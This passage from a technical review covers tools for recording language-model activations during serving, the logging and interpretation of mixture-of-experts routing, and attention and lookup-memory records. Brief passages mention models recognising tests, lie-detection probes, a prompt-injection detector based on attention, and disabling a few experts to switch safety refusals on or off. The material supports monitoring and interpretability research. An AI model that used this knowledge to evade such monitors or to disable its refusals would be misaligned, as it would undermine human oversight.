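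If the remaining hooks still produce too much data, DMI-Lib can drop requests from the record. Before each step, the host lists the requests to keep, and the copy operation skips the rows of the others. The list can change at every step without a new graph. In the overload test, dropping requests cut the added running time from 692 to 56 percent of the normal running time. The model still answers the dropped requests, but DMI-Lib doesn't record their internals.

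Dropping activations is reasonable when collecting research data, if the researcher accounts for the uneven sample. It would be a mistake for a safety filter that has to check every request. By default, DMI-Lib keeps all activations and lets the model slow down.

A system can also do part of the analysis on the GPU and transfer only the result. OrigaMI runs probes there and sends back a few bytes of scores per request. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can run there too, but they use more resources because they need large matrix multiplications and take memory from the KV cache. Blum and colleagues tested four models and found that an SAE on one layer added 2.6 to 9.1 percent to the time between tokens, and SAEs on five layers added 13.5 to 42.8 percent.

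Some calculations can also wait until the model has finished its reply. In *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models*, Desai, Huang and Zhu (2026) wanted to see which token each layer of a model would predict. Doing this during generation would require scoring every token in the vocabulary at every layer, so they saved the hidden states and calculated the scores from them afterwards. For a model with 80 layers and vectors of 8,192 numbers, the activations from one place in each layer take about 2 GB for 1,500 tokens, which fits easily on a server with several GPUs.

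### Shared batches and very large models

vLLM-Lens, a plug-in from the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI models), supports much larger models than DMI-Lib. Its developers wanted to study open models of several hundred billion parameters or more, partly because researchers had found signs of models recognising tests in some of them but not in smaller ones. The tools available at the time either couldn't run such models or were too slow.

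vLLM-Lens can treat each request differently, such as by recording one layer or adding a steering vector, even though vLLM processes the requests in one batch. Suppose a batch contains one new token from request A, a 500-token prompt from request B and one new token from request C. The tensor at each layer then has 502 rows. vLLM keeps a list of where each request starts and ends (0, 1, 501, 502) and a list of the request IDs. If recording is on for request B only, vLLM-Lens copies just the 500 rows between positions 1 and 501.

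The plug-in moves these rows to host memory, compresses them losslessly and returns them with the finished reply. vLLM sometimes computes a few tokens past the end of the reply, so vLLM-Lens trims the extra activations to keep the record and the text the same length.

Large models also need several GPUs. Under tensor parallelism, each GPU holds part of every layer's weights and computes part of the result. The GPUs add their parts together, which leaves a full copy of the residual stream on each GPU. vLLM-Lens therefore records the stream on only one GPU in the group, but it has to apply steering on all of them to keep the copies identical.

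When a model is split across several GPUs, recording from one GPU captures only part of some signals. In *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents -- Until It Doesn't* (2026), researchers recorded queries and keys from a 35-billion-parameter model on two H100s. Each GPU computed only half of the attention heads, so they saved both halves and joined them afterwards. DMI-Lib records on every GPU separately and labels each piece with the GPU's place in the group. This added 1.7 to 3.3 percent overhead with Qwen3-14B split across several GPUs.

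In its developers' speed test, vLLM-Lens generated 1,000 replies with OPT-30B, an older 30-billion-parameter model from Meta, and recorded the residual stream at one layer for every token. It was about 20 percent slower than vLLM with no recording, but 8 times faster than Hugging Face's standard software, 11 times faster than the vLLM version of NNsight at the time, and 45 times faster than TransformerLens. Much of this advantage comes from vLLM itself, which the developers say is roughly ten times faster than Hugging Face's software without recording.

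The vLLM-Lens developers also ran three lie-detection probes over 371 sample conversations on much larger models, using 16 H100s for each. The run took 3 minutes 22 seconds on DeepSeek V3.2, which has 671 billion parameters, and 4 minutes 26 seconds on Kimi-K2.5, which has one trillion. The method therefore works at that scale, but its overhead on the largest models is unknown because the developers did no matching runs without recording. The main limitation of vLLM-Lens is that it reads and changes only the residual stream. Adding hooks for other signals requires more code, though the developers say coding agents can write it fairly easily.

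### vLLM's own extraction feature

vLLM can also save hidden states without a plug-in. As Schmitt-Ulms explains, the feature reuses a route that already existed for passing hidden states to the small draft models that speed up generation. It installs a dummy draft model that makes no guesses. The dummy stores the hidden states it receives in its own part of the KV cache, and a connector, a component normally used to move cache entries between machines, writes them to disk. Each request produces one file with its token IDs and the hidden states from the chosen layers.

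The first version saved only the prompt's hidden states and made the engine wait during each write. According to the newer documentation, vLLM's *Hidden State Extraction*, users can now also save the hidden states of generated tokens, and several threads write to disk in the background. The operator still has to turn off chunked prefill, which splits long prompts into pieces so that other requests don't wait behind them. On a busy server with long prompts, turning it off could slow requests more than the recording does.

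According to vLLM's documentation, the hidden states from the last layer come without the model's final normalisation, so anyone computing logits from them has to apply it first. An optional setting lets clients choose where the server saves their files. vLLM recommends it only for trusted clients, because it lets them write anywhere on the machine.

ProjectDMX's *DMI vs. vLLM Hidden State Extraction* compares vLLM's hidden-state extraction with DMI-Lib on Qwen3-4B during prefill on one A100, excluding storage overhead. At a batch size of 32, vLLM's feature lowered throughput by 41.7 percent, so the same prompts took about 72 percent longer. DMI-Lib lowered throughput by 2.7 percent while capturing about 13 times as much data per token. According to ProjectDMX's *Beyond Hidden States*, vLLM captured 37 hidden-state tensors, and DMI-Lib captured those plus the queries, keys, values, feed-forward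 inputs and outputs, and logits.

This comparison probably overstates how well DMI-Lib would perform over a long run. Qwen3-4B's hidden states are vectors of 2,560 numbers, so 37 of them take about 190 KB per token at 16-bit precision, and 13 times that is about 2.5 MB. At the reported speed of 23,995 tokens a second, DMI-Lib would have captured about 59 GB a second. An A100's PCIe link can carry only about 32 GB a second to the host. Either buffers held the excess during a short test or some of the data never reached the host, and neither would work for hours of recording.

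### vLLM Hook

vLLM Hook is a plug-in from IBM for recording or changing selected parts of a model on vLLM. The user lists the parts in a configuration file. One example file names 41 attention heads in an IBM Granite model and asks for their queries at the last token only. A separate analyser then combines these with the saved keys to recompute the attention weights, and checks whether the model is paying less attention than usual to its original instructions, which can indicate a prompt injection (hidden instructions in the input that try to take over the model).

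In their published test of vLLM Hook, Yu and colleagues used the first version. At one request a second, users waited 152 to 252 milliseconds for the first token, compared with 12 to 34 milliseconds without recording. That version copied data synchronously and prevented CUDA graph replay. In *vLLM Hook v1*, Ko, Fang and colleagues (2026) describe a redesign that puts recording and steering inside the CUDA graph by default. They call the remaining decoding overhead small, which is plausible because in-graph recording works well in DMI-Lib and OrigaMI, but it needs independent measurement. The new version still supports PyTorch hooks for custom uses, but these run only in eager mode.

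vLLM Hook is most useful when a monitor needs a few values from known places. Saving only the last token's hidden state keeps the recording time the same however long the prompt is, according to IBM's *vLLM.hook*, the project's repository page. IBM also points out that vLLM's own extraction feature uses GPU memory that would otherwise go to the KV cache.

### NNsight and the shared NDIF service

NNsight is slower than the vLLM plug-ins in most of these tests but much more flexible. A researcher writes ordinary Python code that refers to points inside the model, such as the output of layer 12, and NNsight runs the code when the model reaches those points. A few lines can save a value, replace it or copy it from one prompt's run into another's. This suits the early stage of a project, when the researcher doesn't yet know which values matter and changes the code many times a day.

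NNsight can also send the code to the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), the shared service introduced earlier, which returns only the values the code saves. However, researchers can use only the models NDIF hosts, and they have to send it their prompts, which rules out most private data. NDIF also can't record a company's live traffic, because that traffic runs on the company's own servers.

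### Choosing a tool

Almost all of these speed figures come from developers testing their own tools. They know how to get the best from those tools and may be less careful with the alternatives. vLLM-Lens's developers acknowledge that they tuned it on the computer cluster they used for the comparison. The tests also differ in model, hardware, serving software and the amount of data recorded, so a 20 percent slowdown in one test and a 7 percent slowdown in another don't show which tool is faster.

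NNsight's measured overhead depends heavily on the setup and version. Yu and colleagues measured 54 to 71 percent overhead with hundreds of hooks, but Blum and colleagues measured 154 percent for steering a single layer because they compared it with a much faster baseline. The vLLM version of NNsight was 11 times slower than vLLM-Lens in the OPT-30B test. In a later test by the vLLM-Lens developers, a newer development version of NNsight was as fast as vLLM-Lens on one GPU and 1.9 times slower on four.

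| Tool | What it can record | Largest model in the tests above | Reported slowdown | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch hooks | Inputs and outputs of any module | 14 billion parameters | 34–60% with seven hooks per layer | Quick experiments on small models |
| NNsight | Almost any value, with easy changes to the model | 30 billion; larger models through NDIF | 54–71% in the same test | Exploring a model, or working without a GPU server |
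| DMI-Lib | Most tensors, but not attention weights under fast attention routines | 14 billion | 0.4–6.8% in the same test | Recording many signals from a supported model |
| vLLM-Lens | Residual stream | 1 trillion | About 20% for one layer of OPT-30B | Probes and steering on very large open models |
| vLLM's extraction feature | Hidden states at chosen layers | 4 billion | 20–42% lower prefill throughput | Building datasets of hidden states without extra software |
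| vLLM Hook v1 | Hidden states, queries and keys | Not tested in this version | "Small", according to its developers | Monitors that need a few known layers or heads |
| OrigaMI | Eight places in each layer, and large attention weights | 123 billion | About 2% on average, without SAEs | Several monitors that an operator turns on and off |

For models with more than about 100 billion parameters, vLLM-Lens is the safest choice if the researcher needs only the residual stream. For smaller models, it makes sense to start with PyTorch hooks or NNsight and switch to a faster tool after deciding which signals to record. Before a long recording, the researcher should run the same requests with and without capture, using the real prompt lengths and request rate. The test should last long enough to fill the buffers, since a shorter one can miss an overloaded link.

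## Recording and reading expert routing

Expert numbers take up little space, and serving engines now return them as a standard option. Developers added this option for reinforcement learning, where the training software has to reuse the experts that ran during inference. This reuse doesn't require knowing what the experts are for. Interpreting the numbers is harder because most experts seem to respond to a mixture of unrelated things.

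### How a router picks experts

For each token, the router multiplies its input vector x by a learned matrix W, which gives one logit per expert: s = xW. It keeps the k experts with the highest logits. In the Qwen3 models, as Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, set out, a softmax over the chosen experts then gives each one a weight:

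gᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ), where j runs over the k chosen experts.

The layer's output is the weighted sum of the chosen experts' outputs, Σ gᵢEᵢ(x). Some other models apply the softmax to all the experts' scores before choosing, so the chosen weights don't sum to one. DeepSeek-V3 uses a sigmoid instead of a softmax.

A log that records only the indices of the selected experts omits their weights and how close other experts came to being selected. Suppose a router with k = 2 gives experts A, B and C logits of 2.0, 1.00 and 0.99 for one token, and 2.0, 1.9 and −1.0 for a second. The log shows A and B for both tokens. But B's weight is 0.27 for the first token and 0.48 for the second, and a rounding error could have put C in B's place for the first.

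*RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) measures how close the router's choice was using a margin, mᵢ = sᵢ − τᵢ, where τᵢ is the k-th highest logit among the other experts. The router chooses expert i when the margin is positive. In the example, expert B's margin is 0.01 for the first token and 2.9 for the second.

For DeepSeek-V3, storing every expert's score would take about 30 KB per token. Storing only the indices and scores of the top nine experts in each layer would take about 2 KB, and would still preserve the selected experts' weights and show which unselected expert came closest to being chosen.

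### Why engines return expert numbers

In reinforcement learning, a model writes replies to problems, a program or another model grades them, and training changes the weights to make the better replies more likely. Developers usually generate the replies with a fast serving engine such as SGLang, then use separate training software, such as NVIDIA's Megatron, to recompute each token's probability and update the weights.

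The generation and training programs run the same model, but they add numbers in different orders, so rounding makes their results differ slightly. The effect is usually small in a model without experts, but in a mixture of experts it can change which of two nearly tied experts runs. *Miles v0.1* (2026), a technical report on RadixArk's training software, gives the example of a token that experts 2 and 7 process during generation but experts 2 and 8 process during training. The training update then changes expert 8, which had no part in producing the token, and leaves expert 7 unchanged.

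Inference and training software often route the same tokens to different experts. Ma and colleagues generated answers to 2,048 mathematics problems with Qwen3-30B-A3B on SGLang, then ran the same text through Megatron. About 10 percent of the routers selected different experts, and 94 percent of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer.

This also limits how well a researcher can reconstruct routing from a token log. Recomputed activations may be close to the originals, but if the second run uses different software, nearly every token's list of experts will differ in at least one entry. Recording the choices during the original run avoids this problem.

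The remedy that Ma and colleagues propose, Rollout Routing Replay, records the chosen experts during generation and forces the trainer to use them. Let Iᵢ be 1 if the serving engine chose expert i and 0 otherwise. The trainer computes its own logits s and uses the weights

gᵢ = Iᵢ exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ Iⱼ exp(sⱼ), where j runs over all experts.

The trainer recomputes the routing weights, so it can still adjust the router and needs only the selected experts' index numbers from the engine. This is why the engines' logs leave out the weights and the experts that were almost selected.

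Replay reduced the KL divergence between the two programs' token probabilities (a measure of how far they disagree) from 0.0015 to 0.00075. A comparable model without experts had a divergence of 0.00064. In one training run without replay, using the common reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO, the model collapsed at step 60. With replay, training continued to its planned end at step 180, and the best average score on four mathematics benchmarks rose from 62.2 to 71.8. Replay made each step take about 3.5 percent longer.

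Training can also avoid a collapse without replay. In another setting, Ma and colleagues found that GSPO, an algorithm that reweights whole replies instead of single tokens, also reached step 180 without it. Its best average was 66.8, compared with 68.1 for GRPO with replay. *Relax* (2026), on another training system, reports that replay reduced the mismatch in token probabilities by about 38 percent, but rewards followed the same path with and without it. The RadixArk team left replay off in its main example, a run on a 744-billion-parameter model. The team notes that many other things contribute to the mismatch when generation and training overlap.

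The name "router replay" can also refer to a record from the trainer. *Router Replay (R2/R3)*, a guide for the Swift training toolkit, lists two modes. R2 records routing in the training software and R3 records it in the serving engine, so only R3 records what happened during inference.

### How vLLM records routing

When an operator turns on expert capture, vLLM returns one array of expert numbers for the prompt and another for each reply. According to vLLM's *Routed Experts Replay*, the guide for version 0.21.0, each array has the shape [tokens, MoE layers, k], so a 100-token prompt to DeepSeek-V3 would give a 100 × 58 × 8 array. Each number is a 16-bit integer. If a client requests several replies to one prompt, vLLM returns the prompt's array only once.

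As in DMI-Lib, the capture runs inside the CUDA graph. Each MoE layer writes its expert choices to a fixed GPU buffer, which vLLM copies to the host while the GPU runs the next forward pass. When several GPUs share each layer, each fills its own buffer, but only one sends its data to the host.

In the developers' test, with prompts and replies of 1,024 tokens each, capture reduced throughput by about 2 percent. The buffer took about 14 MB on each GPU for a model with 40 MoE layers and 22 experts per token. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, didn't change.

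*Miles v0.1* points out that moving routing data can be a larger burden than capturing it. A 32,000-token exchange with a 60-layer model that uses eight experts per token produces about 60 MB of routing data at 32 bits per number, or about 30 MB at the 16 bits vLLM uses. The overhead of replay also depends on the training system. Each step took 32 percent longer in veRL, which is widely used, and 1.9 percent longer in *Relax*.

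The log has several gaps:

- Cached prompt tokens have −1 in place of expert numbers, because no router runs for them. In Python, index −1 means the last item in a list, so a careless tally would credit every missing entry to the last expert.
- If the engine preempts a request (stops it to free memory and restarts it later), vLLM discards the routing it has collected so far and returns no array for that request. It gives no other warning. Preemption mostly happens when memory is short, so the missing requests are probably not a random sample.
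- With speculative decoding, the model checks several guessed tokens at once and rejects some of them. vLLM trims the array to the accepted tokens, so the log doesn't show which experts processed the rejected guesses.
- The final token of a reply has no routing, because the model stops before processing it. The record of a whole exchange therefore has one row fewer than the number of tokens.
- vLLM returns the arrays only when a request finishes, so a filter can't use them to stop a reply partway through.

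Newer vLLM code seems to at least partly close the first two gaps. It keeps expert numbers in host memory under the same slot numbers as the KV cache, so a request that reuses cached tokens can reuse their routing too. The numbers also survive preemption for as long as the cached blocks do. This store can take several gigabytes, even though it uses only 8 bits per number for models with up to 256 experts. Unwritten slots contain zeros, and zero is a valid expert number, so a missing entry would be harder to spot than one marked −1.

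NVIDIA's NeMo RL uses the trainer's own router for any token with missing expert numbers and replays the recorded routing for the rest, according to NVIDIA's *Router Replay*. It also logs the share of missing entries, which should be close to zero. An optional trace checks that each token keeps the right expert numbers while the software packs sequences together and splits them across GPUs. Anyone analysing the log for other purposes should make the same two checks.

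### What makes a router choose an expert

Lasy and colleagues favour the superposed specialisation hypothesis, which holds that each expert handles an assortment of unrelated, fine-grained features. An expert log would be easy to interpret under the alternative, which they call the domain specialisation hypothesis, where each expert handles one subject, such as medicine or French. Under either hypothesis, each expert has to handle several fine-grained categories, because text contains far more of them than a layer has experts. The hypotheses differ on whether the categories that share an expert are similar.

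They tested two open models: gpt-oss-20b, which uses 4 of 32 experts per layer for each token, and OLMoE-1B-7B, which uses 8 of 64. They first trained a classifier for each expert to predict, from a token's active SAE features, whether the router would choose that expert. They scored the classifiers by F1, which combines precision (the share of predicted selections that were correct) with recall (the share of actual selections that were predicted).

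At layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b, the SAE features scored a macro-F1 (F1 averaged over all experts) of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for a classifier that used an equal number of raw activation values and 0.30 for a lookup table based on the current token. The features scored 0.79 at layer 20 but only 0.44 at layer 16, where the SAE reconstructed activations worst and raw values scored higher than the features. At layer 4, the features scored 0.57, barely above the 0.54 for a lookup table based on the current and previous tokens.

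The router's choice is easy to calculate from its input and weights, so these classifiers are useful mainly for showing how much of the choice the features account for. Some of the shortfall may arise because the SAE reads the residual stream before the layer's attention, while the router acts after attention has added more information.

To compare the hypotheses, Lasy and colleagues estimated how much each feature f supports the choice of expert i, using

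c = z_f (d_f · ∇mᵢ),

where z_f is the feature's strength, d_f its direction and ∇mᵢ the gradient of the expert's margin. They ranked features by how much higher their positive contributions were when the router chose the expert than when it didn't. They gave each feature to at most one expert and took the top 20 for each. A language model then wrote a short description of every feature, and a standard algorithm sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning.

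An expert's 20 features fell into an average of 11.3 clusters at layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 at layer 15 of OLMoE. Random features would fall into about 17 clusters, while the features of an expert with one domain should all fall into one. An expert's features are therefore more alike than random features but too varied for a single domain.

However, one cluster is a strict standard for a domain, since "medicine" could easily cover several of the 50. Assigning each feature to only one expert may also have separated related features. On the other hand, the chance figure assumes clusters of equal size, and uneven clusters would lower that figure and make the experts look closer to random.

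A simpler test without SAEs gave a similar result. Lasy and colleagues ran about 10 million tokens from 16 labelled sources, such as GitHub and ArXiv, through gpt-oss-20b. A few experts were strongly skewed towards one source, but most received tokens from each source at close to its overall rate. In 2024, the developers of Mixtral, an earlier MoE model, also found no obvious link between experts and topics.

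### How well descriptions predict routing

The RouterInterp method describes experts in words. For each of an expert's top 45 features, it collects passages where the feature is active, including some where the router chooses the expert and some where it doesn't. Claude Sonnet 5 reads both sets and writes one description of the expert. GPT-5.6 Luna then uses the description to judge whether new passages contain tokens that went to the expert.

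One description of an expert at layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b lists code and mathematical notation, the endings of brand names, injuries such as bruises and blisters, and electronic components such as diodes. The table shows the average F1 for each method.

| Basis of the prediction | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE-1B-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup of the expert's most frequent tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Description from passages where the expert had most effect | 0.38 | 0.31 |
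| Description from passages where the router chose the expert | 0.42 | Not reported |
| RouterInterp | 0.49 | 0.60 |

Most of RouterInterp's improvement over token statistics on gpt-oss-20b doesn't require an SAE, though Lasy and colleagues credit the SAE features for the method's advantage. Having a language model describe whole passages raises the score from 0.30 to 0.42, and grouping the passages by SAE feature raises it to 0.49.

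A score of 0.49 also leaves much of the routing unexplained, although always answering yes would score 0.26. In a version of RouterInterp with nearly the same score, precision was 0.47 and recall 0.64, so more than half of the passages the scorer matched to a description didn't involve the expert, and it missed about a third of those that did. The scorer seems reasonable because it agreed with human raters on 86 percent of 150 examples, and the raters agreed with each other on 81 percent.

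The descriptions cover when an expert runs, but not what it does with the token. Bruises and diodes may share an expert because they need similar processing, or because they rarely appear together and so don't interfere. Lasy and colleagues leave this question open and haven't tried the method on larger models with shared experts, such as DeepSeek-V3.

Combinations of experts may be more informative than single experts. In each layer, gpt-oss-20b can choose 35,960 different sets of four, so a set could have a much more specific meaning than a single expert. Lasy and colleagues suggest studying these sets, or a token's path through successive layers, as future work. This requires a record of the experts chosen for every token, so it can't be done if an operator keeps only the total use of each expert.

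### Load balancing

A router's choices also reflect a training goal unrelated to meaning, which is to use the experts evenly. If developers don't intervene, routers tend to send most tokens to a few experts, and the rest get little training. Developers usually address this by adding a penalty for uneven use.

Lasy and colleagues argue that this penalty discourages experts from specializing in a single subject. If a training batch is mostly legal text, sending all of it to one legal expert would incur a large penalty, so the router learns to spread legal tokens across many experts. The argument is strongest for batches with few topics. OLMoE's batches contained 4 million tokens, probably enough for thousands of documents, so the effect may be weak there unless the penalty applied to smaller parts of the batch. Nobody has tested this explanation on these models by retraining them with different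 batch sizes.

DeepSeek-V3's load correction changes each expert's score before the router chooses, so the router may choose an expert with a lower raw score than one it leaves out. A researcher who recomputes the choices from raw scores alone will get some of them wrong.

### Routers designed to be readable

In *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) try to make the router more interpretable by giving each expert a learned vector called an anchor. The router scores expert i by rᵢ = τ cos(h, aᵢ), where h is the token's vector, aᵢ is the anchor and τ is a learned scale. For a given τ, the score depends only on the angle between the two vectors.

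Ternovtsii and Bilak compared routing with anchors to an ordinary router in small four-layer models with 256 experts per layer. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 12.57 with anchors and 12.45 without, and the experts were about equally specialised in both. They conclude that specialisation depends mainly on how developers train the model, including how they balance the load across experts and whether they exclude padding (filler tokens that make sequences equally long) from the calculation.

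They consider the anchor router easier to inspect, but the benefit looks small because an anchor is still a list of 512 learned numbers. Knowing that a token lies close to an anchor explains little until someone works out what the anchor represents.

Using many more experts may help more. Lasy and colleagues cite two 2025 studies, by Park and colleagues and by Yang and colleagues, in which routing became easier to interpret as the number of experts grew. They add that Yang and colleagues' design needs more experts than is efficient for a given amount of computation.

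### Switching experts off

Other recent studies, which Lasy and colleagues also review, have found experts with more recognisable specialities. Bandarkar and colleagues (2026) found that some experts in multilingual models favour particular languages. Herbst and colleagues (2026) reported F1 scores above 0.8 for descriptions of most experts, though half of their test examples were positive, so always answering yes would have scored 0.67.

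Two other studies ran causal tests. Fayyaz and colleagues (2026) could reliably turn a model's safety refusals on or off by disabling a small set of experts. Lasby and colleagues (2026) removed half of a model's experts and kept most of its quality on specific tasks, such as writing code.

Neither result shows that the experts do only one thing. The pruning result shows that a model can generate code without half its experts, but the half that remain may also do many other jobs. Lasy and colleagues similarly note that an expert that often runs on Spanish may run mostly on other text. Such an expert could still help identify the language of a long document, because a slight preference becomes clear over thousands of tokens, but its use on any single token would be little evidence of that token's language.

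Disabling an expert also has side effects. If the router replaces it with the next-highest-scoring expert, the test measures the difference between the two experts, not the contribution of the first. If the router adds no replacement, the layer's output changes for every token that would have used the missing expert, whatever the topic. As a control, the researcher should therefore disable other experts that are used equally often in the same layers and check that the behaviour stays the same.

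## Recording what the model reads from memory

A routing log shows which of the model's weights processed a token, but not what stored information the model read. Inside the network, attention reads the KV cache, which holds vectors for the earlier tokens of the same request. Some models also read a lookup table learned in training. People can easily mistake the numbers from either kind of read for an explanation of the answer.

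### Why attention weights are hard to save

The simplest attention program scores every query against every key and writes the scores to the GPU's main memory. It then converts the scores to attention weights, writes those to memory too, and uses them to compute a weighted sum of the value vectors. A hook could copy the weights. But for a prompt of 8,192 tokens, the attention weights for a single DeepSeek-V3 layer would take up 17 GB, and half of them would be zeros because no token can attend to later ones. At 32,768 tokens they would take up 275 GB, more than three H100s can hold.

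Serving engines avoid this with fused kernels such as FlashAttention. A kernel is a program that runs on the GPU, and a fused kernel combines several operations in one pass. It loads a block of keys and values into a small, fast memory on the chip, uses them and moves on to the next block. For each query it keeps only the largest score so far (m), a running total (ℓ) and a running output vector (o). When a block with scores sⱼ and value vectors vⱼ arrives, the kernel computes

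m′ = max(m, largest sⱼ)

ℓ′ = e^(m − m′) ℓ + Σ e^(sⱼ − m′)

o′ = e^(m − m′) o + Σ e^(sⱼ − m′) vⱼ

After the last block, the head's output is o/ℓ. Computing the weight on token j, e^(sⱼ − m)/ℓ, requires the final m and ℓ, but by the time the kernel has them, it has discarded the scores from the earlier blocks. A hook therefore has no weights to copy, so DMI-Lib, the capture tool by Yu and colleagues, can't record them without changes to the kernel.

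A researcher who needs the weights can switch to the simple program and accept its memory use, recompute the weights alongside the fused kernel, or modify the kernel. In the OrigaMI tests described earlier, recomputing added more than four times as much delay as exporting only the large weights from a modified kernel.

A smaller record is the number L = m + log ℓ for each head, which some kernels can already return because training uses it. A researcher can later compute a token's score s from the query and the cached key, and then its weight as e^(s − L), without processing the rest of the context. For DeepSeek-V3, L takes about 31 KB per token at 4 bytes per head. The queries take 3 MB per token, so this works best when the researcher saves them for only a few layers.

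Another option is to save only the positions each head attends to most. Eight positions and their weights, at 6 bytes a pair, take 0.37 MB per token across all of DeepSeek-V3's heads, however long the context is. The full weights take 128 MB per token at 8,192 tokens of context, and more as the context grows. The record should also include the sum of the eight weights. Otherwise, a head that puts 95 percent of its attention on eight tokens looks much like one that puts 10 percent there and spreads the rest over thousands.

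### Positions chosen by a sparse-attention selector

Some models choose a limited set of tokens before attention runs, and that choice is much easier to record. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) introduced DeepSeek Sparse Attention, in which a small scoring network called the lightning indexer picks the cache entries that each token may read. For the current token t and an earlier token s, it computes

I(t, s) = Σⱼ wⱼ ReLU(qⱼ · kₛ),

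where j runs over a few indexer heads, wⱼ and qⱼ come from token t, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The layer keeps the entries with the highest scores and ignores the rest. According to *IndexCache* (2026), it keeps 2,048, and each layer makes its own choice.

The indexer has to pass its list of selected positions to the attention kernel, so a hook can copy the list without changing how attention works. With 2,048 positions per layer, 61 layers and 4 bytes per position, the lists take 0.5 MB per token. For contexts under 65,536 tokens, it takes less space for each layer to store one bit per earlier token, set to 1 if the layer selected that token. At 8,192 tokens of context, this takes 62 KB across all layers. Below 2,048 tokens, each layer selects every earlier token, so the lists don't need to be stored.

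These selections are most useful for showing what a layer didn't read. If token 300 wasn't selected, its cache entry had exactly zero weight in that layer for the token being processed. Its content could still have arrived indirectly, through another token that read it in an earlier layer. A selected position may have received a large weight or almost none.

The indexer's scores don't settle this either, because they are not attention weights. The indexer computes its queries and keys with different learned matrices from the ones attention uses (*AttentionIndex*, 2026), and its scores don't sum to one. The scores are somewhat related to attention, since developers first train the indexer to match the layer's attention weights combined across heads. But a token that matters to only one head could still rank low in the combined weights.

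The selections can also depend on the serving software. *AttentionIndex* speeds up selection with an approximate search, which can miss some of the exact top entries. *IndexCache* reuses selections across layers. A researcher who reruns a transcript with exact selection may therefore get a different list from the one the original server used. In models that compress the cache, such as DeepSeek-V4, an entry can cover several neighbouring tokens, so the log can't point to a single word.

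### Attention sinks

In many models, a record of the positions that receive the most attention includes the first token far more often than its content justifies. A token that receives a lot of attention but carries little content is called an attention sink. *Gated Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that the first token received 47 percent of the attention in experiments by Qiu and colleagues (2025).

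The usual explanation is that attention weights have to sum to one. If a head attends to opening brackets and the text has none, its weight still has to go somewhere, and training favours a token whose value vector adds little to the output. The first token suits this role because every later token can attend to it.

Experiments by Qiu and colleagues fit this explanation. The researchers multiplied attention's output by learned gates between 0 and 1, which let the model reduce a head's output when it wasn't useful. The gates averaged about 0.12, and attention to the first token fell below 5 percent. Qwen3-Next and related models now use this mechanism, so a record of their attention should also include the gate values, because a gate can remove most of a head's output even when an attention weight is large.

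When a researcher averages attention over all heads, a sink may make the first token appear to be the most important word in the prompt. Deleting that token's weight and rescaling the others can be just as misleading. Suppose a head gives 0.90 to the first token, 0.06 to a person's name and 0.04 to everything else. After rescaling, the name has 0.60, and a head that was nearly idle appears to focus on the name. It is better to report the sink's weight separately and leave the other weights unchanged.

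### Whether attention weight shows what mattered

Researchers have argued since at least 2019 about whether attention weights explain a model's output. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace tested mainly small recurrent networks with one attention layer. The weights often agreed poorly with other measures of a word's importance, such as how much removing the word changed the prediction. Jain and Wallace also found very different weights that gave almost the same prediction.

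A small example illustrates the second result. If two tokens have the same value vector, attention weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give the same output as weights of 0.1 and 0.9. The weights show which token received more attention, but the prediction doesn't depend on which one it was.

In *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that Jain and Wallace had changed the weights for each example separately, without training a model that would produce them. When Wiegreffe and Pinter trained models to produce alternative weights, those weights were less useful than the originals for guiding a simpler classifier. They also argued that an explanation doesn't have to be the only possible one. Even if other weights would have worked, the actual weights may still have played a part.

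A better measurement can settle some of this disagreement, though part of it is about what counts as an explanation. A head adds αⱼvⱼ to its output for each token j, where αⱼ is the weight and vⱼ the value vector, so the length of that product is a better guide to the token's contribution than the weight alone. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020), Kobayashi and colleagues applied this measure to BERT, an earlier transformer, and found that separator tokens received a lot of attention but contributed little because their value vectors were small. The KV cache already holds the value vectors this measure needs.

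By layer 30 of a large language model, the cached vector for a token contains information from the tokens before it. A head that attends to a full stop may therefore be reading a summary of the sentence, so its attention doesn't show that the punctuation itself mattered. Attention weights are good evidence of which position a head read from, but a causal test is needed to find out whether the answer depended on that read, such as blocking the read and generating the answer again.

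### How Engram looks up a phrase

The lookup memory in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Engram, works in four steps. Suppose the model has just read "Princess of Wales".

1. It compresses the tokens. Variants such as "Wales" and "wales" get the same ID, which reduces the vocabulary from 129,280 entries to 99,092.
2. It hashes short phrases. The last two, three and four tokens each go through eight hash functions, which gives 24 row numbers.
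3. It fetches the rows. Each has 256 numbers, and the model joins them into one vector e of 6,144 numbers.
4. It gates the result. The model computes a key k = W_K e and a value v = W_V e, where both matrices are learned, and adds αv to the residual stream.

The gate α compares the key with the token's current vector h. In the original design by Cheng and colleagues, it is

α = sigmoid(norm(h) · norm(k) / √d),

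where norm rescales a vector to a standard size and d is its length. The tables have far fewer rows than there are possible phrases, so unrelated phrases sometimes share a row. The eight hash functions make it unlikely that two phrases share all their rows, and the gate can suppress a result that doesn't fit the context.

The released model computes its gates with a slightly different formula from the one in the original paper. Before applying the sigmoid, it takes the square root of the scaled product's magnitude and restores the sign (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Let the Gate Decide*). For a scaled product of −4, the original formula gives a gate of 0.02 and the released model's gives 0.12, so a researcher who recomputes gates from the original paper would get the wrong values.

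Only the fourth step uses the model's state. The row numbers can be computed from the tokens, so only the gates are worth adding to a token log. A list of row numbers contains less information than the tokens because compression merges spelling variants and hashing merges unrelated phrases. An operator might still count how often each row number appears to decide which rows to keep in fast memory.

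A researcher can estimate the gates without the full 203 GB of tables. Chen and colleagues computed the gates from a copy of the tables compressed to about one bit per number. At each position, the correlation with the original gates was at least 0.989.

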